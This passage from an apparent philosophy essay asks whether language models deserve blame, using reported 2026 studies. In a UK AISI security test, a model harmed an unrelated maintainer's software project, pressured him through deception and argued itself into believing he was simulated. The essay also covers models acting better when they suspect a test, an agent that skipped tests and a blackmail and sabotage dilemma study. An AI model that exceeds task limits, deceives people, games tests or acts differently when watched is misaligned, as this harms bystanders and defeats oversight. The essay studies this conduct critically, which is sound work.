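|---|---|---|
| Weights | None | Changes them |
| The conversation that did wrong | Changes it from then on | Usually too late |
| Character | None outside that conversation | Changes it, if the training carries over |

This makes a forward-looking justification of blame harder to defend. A rebuke improves the conversation in which the wrong was done, but only for perhaps an hour. The lasting improvement comes in later conversations, which had no part in the wrong.

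The weights are the weakest candidate for blame, because they recognise no reasons and do nothing while stored on a disk, and the same weights can produce characters that behave differently. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a fictional scenario in which an AI could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, although the rate was still high for Claude.

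Resentment responds to ill will or indifference, which are traits of a character, not of a model's weights. Its most plausible target is the character as it appears in one conversation, rather than the character in general. The character in that conversation did the specific act, such as deleting someone's photographs, has a record of it and can be asked about it. Its abilities are hard to judge from one conversation, so researchers have to estimate them from how the same model behaves in many others.

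### Recognising moral reasons

Models are good at recognising moral reasons that somebody has already picked out for them. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models. They think that models understand morality far better than they behave, which they find unsurprising because models "are not integrated individuals". They found that nearly all the papers used cases in which the morally relevant facts were already prominent. Only one paper gave models a raw stream of information and left them to find those facts, and only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed to know more before judging.

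A model could have high receptivity when a user asks whether a manager may hide a safety fault from customers, but low receptivity when it is acting as an agent sorting four hundred emails about delivery dates and one line mentions the fault. The model only has to weigh what is in the user's question, whereas nobody will ask it whether the line in the email matters. The surveyed papers mostly measure receptivity in the first kind of situation.

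They are also a limited guide to whether a model recognises reasons in a pattern, as Fischer and Ravizza require. Only 28 of the 69 tested whether a model was consistent, for example by giving it similar cases, while 52 compared its verdicts with a reference standard, such as crowd workers' answers. Sixty-six used fixed sets of cases, and newer models may have been trained on some of them. A model trained on the accepted answer about Tom's sandwich may repeat it but be unable to answer a similar question about his lunch.

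### A test that reached real people

Some evidence about less tidy situations came from an accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could solve a computer-security challenge. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the model took harmful action against a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and used deception to pressure the maintainer. No real-world harm resulted. Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic uses for generally released models were off.

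Mythos 5 had written that the maintainer was a simulated character. If it believed this, it had an excuse, like an actor who fires a prop gun that someone has secretly loaded. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how the model would act with better information.

Long tasks produce more text than a model can handle at once, so the model writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before a harmful step and reworded the parts that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. From each version of the summary, they did two things separately:

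1. They let the model continue the task, with a simulator standing in for the internet.
2. They asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that continuing would be harmful and outside the task, but its conduct didn't change. It continued in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications, counting runs where it prepared or attempted harm as well as those where it completed it. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to continue, it still did in 3 of 25 runs.

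Mythos 5 was not alone in this. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued conduct that they said, when asked, would harm real people. But the result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and conduct in three models.

It is tempting to compare Mythos 5 to Tess, the teenager who recognised 90 moral reasons and acted on 45. But Tess recognises a reason and fails to act on it on the same occasion. The model's answers and its actions came from separate runs, so a run that did harm may never have contained the thought that it was harmful. In runs where models went on, between 11 and 57 per cent, depending on the model, included any written reasoning about harm to real people or systems. (Those figures leave out runs in which a model thought about harm and stopped, so they understate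 how often models notice it.)

Järviniemi and colleagues also interrupted Mythos 5 after every turn to ask about the maintainer. As the model got further into the task, it answered more often that the maintainer was simulated, though it had found no good evidence for this. Part of the failure therefore seems to be in the model's receptivity, which declined as it worked.

They call this a form of motivated reasoning. They listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than less capable models from the same company, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain them.

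People rarely accept a mistake of this kind as an excuse. If a landlord persuades himself that a boiler is safe because he doesn't want to pay for a new one, his tenants will blame him for not looking harder at the evidence. They assume he could have looked harder, but it is less clear that Mythos 5 could have.

The researchers then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the incident was isolated. Anthropic makes the Opus and Mythos models, and OpenAI makes the GPT models.

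| Model | Runs in which it tried the final harmful step | Main reason it gave when it didn't go through with it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
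| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but only Opus 5.5 seems to have reached it by responding to moral reasons. A system that avoids doing wrong only because an obstacle stops it hasn't shown that it responds to those reasons. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because it reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs.

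### Prohibitions and the reasons behind them

The 16 clarifications alone stopped Mythos 5 in none of 25 runs, and adding the prohibition stopped it in 22. This is evidence of norm representation, because it suggests that something in the model stood for the prohibition and guided what it did. It is weaker evidence of reason sensitivity, because the clarifications gave the model the facts that made its conduct wrong, but it responded only when the summary also included the prohibition. Some small children similarly stop hitting when a parent says "no" but not when the parent says "that hurts her".

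A critic might say that the model had only learned a regularity, since people who write "do not" usually go on to describe someone not doing it. The learner driver showed that she had learned more than a regularity, because she knew that driving at 60 was both usual and forbidden. Opus 5 did something similar in one of the scenarios when it treated a harmful shortcut as both useful and forbidden. The shortcut might have helped it finish its task, but it wrote that the shortcut was "categorically out of scope and not something I will do".

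Representing a requirement is only the third of the four steps from conformity to commitment. A committed driver slows down when she notices that she is over the limit. When models in the replays gave up the harmful course, they typically did not repair the damage already done to the maintainer's project. Repairing it would have been better evidence of commitment than stopping alone.

### Whether training teaches reasons

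If training teaches a model only which actions to avoid in familiar situations, its good conduct there is weak evidence of reason sensitivity. Kutasov and colleagues compared several kinds of training data to see which best reduced misconduct in unfamiliar situations. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on three fictional dilemmas, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Data set sizes are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

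| Added training data | Size | Average misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| An AI in similar dilemmas behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, usually with its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advises people who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Showing the model good behaviour made a large difference when reasons were included and little difference otherwise. The advice data are the most interesting, because the person in these conversations has the dilemma and the AI only discusses it. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader audit of misconduct. But the advice had to be good. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the constitution, and when the researchers left out that step, misconduct was 19 per cent.

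These results resemble the research on parents, in which explaining a child's effect on others seemed to work better than punishment. They suggest that the model learned something more general than a list of forbidden acts, though it may not have learned the reasons themselves. Stories about admirable AIs also reduced misconduct, even though they were not about blackmail or the other test dilemmas. Perhaps both kinds of text just taught the model to write as a more scrupulous character.

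The three dilemmas also can't distinguish a model that understands why blackmail is wrong from one that has become overcautious about everything. A better test would include cases in which the usual reason for a rule doesn't apply. Given a "no dogs" rule, for example, a model trained only in caution would turn away a blind woman's guide dog, while one that grasped the reason for the rule would let it in.

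Later evidence from the same company is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training, meant to make models behave as intended, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly suspect that Mythos 5's training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, the model learned to talk about moral reasons more thoroughly than it learned to act on them, but they lacked the training details needed to settle this.

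### What the minimums imply

Fischer and Ravizza's test depends on which process produced the act. If answering questions and working on tasks are the same kind of process, Mythos 5's good answers count towards its receptivity. If they are different kinds, only its conduct and reasoning on tasks count, and there it seems to miss many of the reasons it can name when asked. Either way, the reactivity condition is easy to meet, because one case of acting on a reason is enough. For example, Järviniemi and colleagues saw models drop a plan against one target after reasoning about harm, though some of them later acted against the maintainer.

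Fischer and Ravizza also require agents to see themselves as apt targets of the reactive attitudes. Developers could train a model to write that it deserves resentment, or that it doesn't, so its statements are poor evidence of whether it meets this requirement. The requirement was already doubtful, because Phil failed it and still seemed an apt target.

Brink and Nelkin ask whether an agent regularly recognises and acts on reasons in similar situations. Good advice about a dilemma is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will act eight hours into a difficult job. By this standard, Mythos 5 falls short on long tasks, while Opus 5 may pass. On Vargas's view, the same model may be a responsible agent in conversation but not on a long task, just as a person may lack the minimum capacity for responsibility only in an examination hall.

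| Minimum | Mythos 5 on long tasks | Opus 5 on long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions | Unclear | Probably meets it |
| Brink and Nelkin | Falls short | May meet it |
| Strong responsiveness | Falls short | Falls short |
| Talbert | Probably meets it | Probably meets it |
| Macnamara | No good evidence | No good evidence |
| Gogoshin | Falls short | Meets it, if it is as reliable unobserved |

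Talbert's condition is the easiest for Mythos 5 to meet, because it requires only competence with reasons in general, and Mythos 5 could say that a real person would be harmed. Macnamara's condition is the hardest to apply, because models apologise readily, and GPT-3 apologised even for correctly saying that 3 + 3 is 6. Sincere acknowledgement should affect what the model does next, so an apology followed by the same conduct would count against its sincerity.

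The table also rests on the assumption that a system that falls short lacks the capacity to do better. Mythos 5 could recognise the harm when asked, and it usually stopped when told to. In a person, we would take these as signs that they could have recognised the harm and stopped without being prompted. If the same is true of Mythos 5, it is more like a negligent adult than a small child, and it may meet Brink and Nelkin's minimum after all. The evidence doesn't settle this, because Mythos 5's training may have failed to give it that ability.

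### What the graded measures imply

Coates and Swenson's distance measure works badly for language models because a program chooses each word partly at random, so the same starting point can lead to very different runs. Mythos 5 stayed within the limits in 34 of AISI's 43 runs, so slightly different random choices would probably have kept it within them in the other nine. If we put that possibility at a distance of 0.1, Mythos 5's reactivity is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91.

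If each clarification instead counts as one step away from the incident, Mythos 5 still hadn't stopped after 16 steps, so *d* is more than 16 and its reactivity is below 1/17, or about 0.06. Counting clarifications is crude, but this figure is a better guide than the one based on the 34 runs. In many of those runs the model may never have come near an opportunity to do harm, and a lucky series of random choices isn't a response to a reason.

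The proportion of scenarios in which a model refrains is at most 0.4 for Mythos 5, 0.99 for Opus 5 and 1 for GPT-5.5. These are upper limits because they treat a model as refraining whenever a practical obstacle ended the run. If those runs could be excluded, GPT-5.5 might lose most of its score.

The choice of situations matters even more than it did for Tess. Suppose a model acts on 81 per cent of the moral reasons it meets in conversation and 20 per cent of those it meets on long tasks. If one customer uses it for conversation four fifths of the time and for long tasks the rest, its overall score is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.2, or about 0.69. If another customer reverses those proportions, the score is about 0.32. With a minimum score of 0.4, the model can fittingly be blamed when it works for the first customer but not for the second. A person's daily life gives us some idea of which situations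 to count, but a model's situations depend on its customers. It seems better to report separate scores for conversation and long tasks than to average them.

### Keshet's argument from commitment

All of these scores rely on a model's answers and actions as evidence of the relevant capacities. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that models built on the transformer, the design behind most language models, don't have these capacities at all.

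1. To be morally responsible, something must be an agent that bears commitments.
2. An agent can bear commitments only if it has intrinsic intentionality and can take its actions as its own.
3. Being an agent of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Systems built on transformers have no intrinsic intentionality and cannot take their actions as their own.
5. So these systems cannot be morally responsible.

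Intentionality is the property of being about something. A thermometer that shows 22°C seems to be about the temperature, but only because people read it that way, so its intentionality is derived. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty. A woman's thought that there is a dog in the yard has intrinsic intentionality because it means something to her, so she is mistaken if there is no dog.

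Premise 3 isn't needed, since the conclusion follows from the other three. Premise 1 is plausible if it requires only the capacity for commitments. If it required more, a swindler who never cared about honesty would escape blame. Keshet doesn't want that result, since he says that deliberately deceiving someone expresses a defective kind of commitment. Premise 2 is plausible too, though it is hard to say what a state needs in order to mean something to the system that has it.

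Premise 4 is the doubtful one. Keshet supports it mainly by describing how these models work. They are trained to predict the next word in human writing. When they run, a program calculates a probability for each possible next word and picks one. He is right that the random variation in this process is not choice.

But a physiologist could describe a brain as cells that fire with certain probabilities, and that wouldn't show that its owner never deliberates. Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis, so he needs to identify some feature of transformers that rules it out, and calling them statistical doesn't do that.

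Keshet suggests that language models lack intentionality because they lack contact with the world, since a model trained only on text learns how words relate to other words. (He thinks models that also take in images and sound are only slightly better off, because text tends to dominate what they produce.) This argument was stronger for earlier models. He says that training doesn't involve sampling, or picking words at random, but that is true only of the first stage. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers or actions and is rewarded for some of them. The OpenAI agent learned to skip tests by trying things out and finding what worked. This kind of contact doesn't guarantee intentionality, since Menace's matchboxes had some too, but Keshet can't rely on models lacking such contact.

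Keshet also answers several objections, including one from functionalists. They hold that a mental state is defined by its causal role, so a system organised in the right way would have beliefs whatever it was made of. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. That is a good reply to someone who looks only at inputs and outputs, but functionalists care about the internal processes that connect them.

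Another objection is that models can argue well about morality. Keshet replies that a model may say that people ought to keep promises and later justify breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two statements or treat either as binding. Researchers could test this claim by showing a model both statements, asking which it stands by, and checking whether its later conduct fits the answer.

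Mythos 5 seems to support Keshet's view, since it called an act harmful in one run and did it in another. But models differ a great deal in this respect, even though they presumably share the transformer design. If the design ruled out commitment, Opus 5 would have no more of it than Mythos 5. Keshet could accept that and say Opus 5 merely behaves better, but then he could not use the bad behaviour of Mythos 5 as evidence for premise 4.

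His argument also doesn't support a threshold view over a graded one. If he is right, language models score zero for norm representation and reason sensitivity, so both kinds of view exempt them from blame.

### Accountability by degrees

If Keshet is wrong, there is a simple argument for holding language models accountable to some degree.

1. A system's fitness for blame depends on how well it can represent moral requirements, recognise moral reasons and act on them.
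2. Some language models can do these things better than a spam filter and less reliably than an adult.
3. There is no level of these abilities below which they count for nothing.
4. So these models are fit for blame to some degree.

Defenders of a threshold reject premise 3. They can say that understanding a demand takes several abilities at once, as it does for the child learning why she must not bite. They can cite Mythos 5, which could identify the harm and follow a prohibition but, on its task, didn't connect the harm to what it was doing. Defenders of a graded view can answer that Mythos 5 sometimes did make this connection and that newer models seem to make it more often.

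Models may not become steadily fitter for blame as they become more capable. Mythos 5 is more capable than Opus 4.8 but behaved much worse in the 100 scenarios. Its skill at the task had grown faster than its reactivity to moral reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that a more capable model may get past practical obstacles that would have stopped a weaker one.

In practice, partial accountability might resemble how adults treat Jane. The woman who lost her photographs could ask the agent what it had overlooked, explain why they mattered, and take away its permission to delete files until it did better. Most of this would be sensible even if the agent deserved no blame, just as it is sensible to keep a dog on a lead. On the graded view, a little sincere disapproval would also be fitting.

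People can easily confuse a low degree of fitness for blame with low confidence that a system is fit at all. Suppose someone thinks there is one chance in five that a model has a fitness of 0.4, and four in five that Keshet is right and it has none. The average is 0.08, but the model's actual fitness is either 0.4 or zero. Similarly, if a woman thinks there is one chance in five that her lodger stole her watch, she should try to find out whether he did, rather than resent him one fifth as much as a thief. Uncertainty about models is a reason for caution about blaming them, but it doesn't support a graded view.

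Some people worry that blaming a model will excuse its makers. Keshet insists that responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions. A graded view is consistent with this, because blame isn't a fixed amount that people must share out. If two men rob a shop together, each may merit full blame. However, Joo's participants had to divide responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. If the public thinks this way, any responsibility it assigns to a model will reduce the share it assigns to others.

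### When a model suspects a test

A model's suspicions can distort its score. It may behave worse than it would towards real people if it thinks nobody in the scenario is real, or better if it thinks somebody is checking its ethics. Järviniemi and colleagues looked for both suspicions in the models' written reasoning. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the results it received were fabricated, so its figure of 32 per cent is hard to interpret.

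In just 2 per cent of runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test. Newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Such suspicion therefore can't have improved Mythos 5's score much, but it might account for some or all of the newer models' improvement, so their good scores are less reliable than its bad one.

A model's overall rate of refraining from harm is of little use unless we also know how often the model suspected a test and how it behaved when it didn't. Suppose a model refrains in 95 runs out of 100. It might suspect a test in 60 runs, refrain in all of them, and refrain in 35 of the other 40, so that its rate when it suspects nothing is 0.875. Or it might suspect a test in 95 runs, refrain in all of them, and do harm in the other five, so that its rate when it suspects nothing is zero.

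Researchers can't measure how often a model suspects it is being tested simply by counting the runs in which it writes that suspicion down. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 identified it as at least partly a test of alignment 45 per cent of the time. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a later model, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It may therefore also suspect a test without writing that down.

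The models that improved still did harm in some replays. Anthropic simulated a separate incident involving Mythos 5. In the simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully much less often than Mythos 5 had, and only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. If they wouldn't have acted the same way towards real people, the harmful runs should hardly count against their reason sensitivity, just as shooting a video game character hardly counts against a player's.

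When a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested, its behaviour is still some evidence of receptivity and control, since it has to recognise which act the testers would object to and be able to refrain. But the behaviour doesn't show whether the model refrained because of the harm, just as nobody could tell why the second driver kept out of the disabled parking bay until the council abolished the fine.

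If blame depends only on capacity, a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could be more fitting to blame than one that never notices the harm it causes. A swindler who is honest whenever the auditors visit has shown that he knows what honesty requires and can manage it, so we blame him more than a clerk who makes mistakes in the accounts. The comparison holds only if the model could also respond to harm for the victim's sake, which its behaviour in front of testers can't establish.

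Evidence from ordinary use would help, since nobody has staged the situation, but it wouldn't remove the problem completely. Models sometimes suspect a simulation there too, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76 per cent for one model's internal use. An agent that wrongly suspects it is being watched may treat people better than it otherwise would, while one that wrongly decides the people are simulated may do to them what Mythos 5 tried to do to the maintainer.
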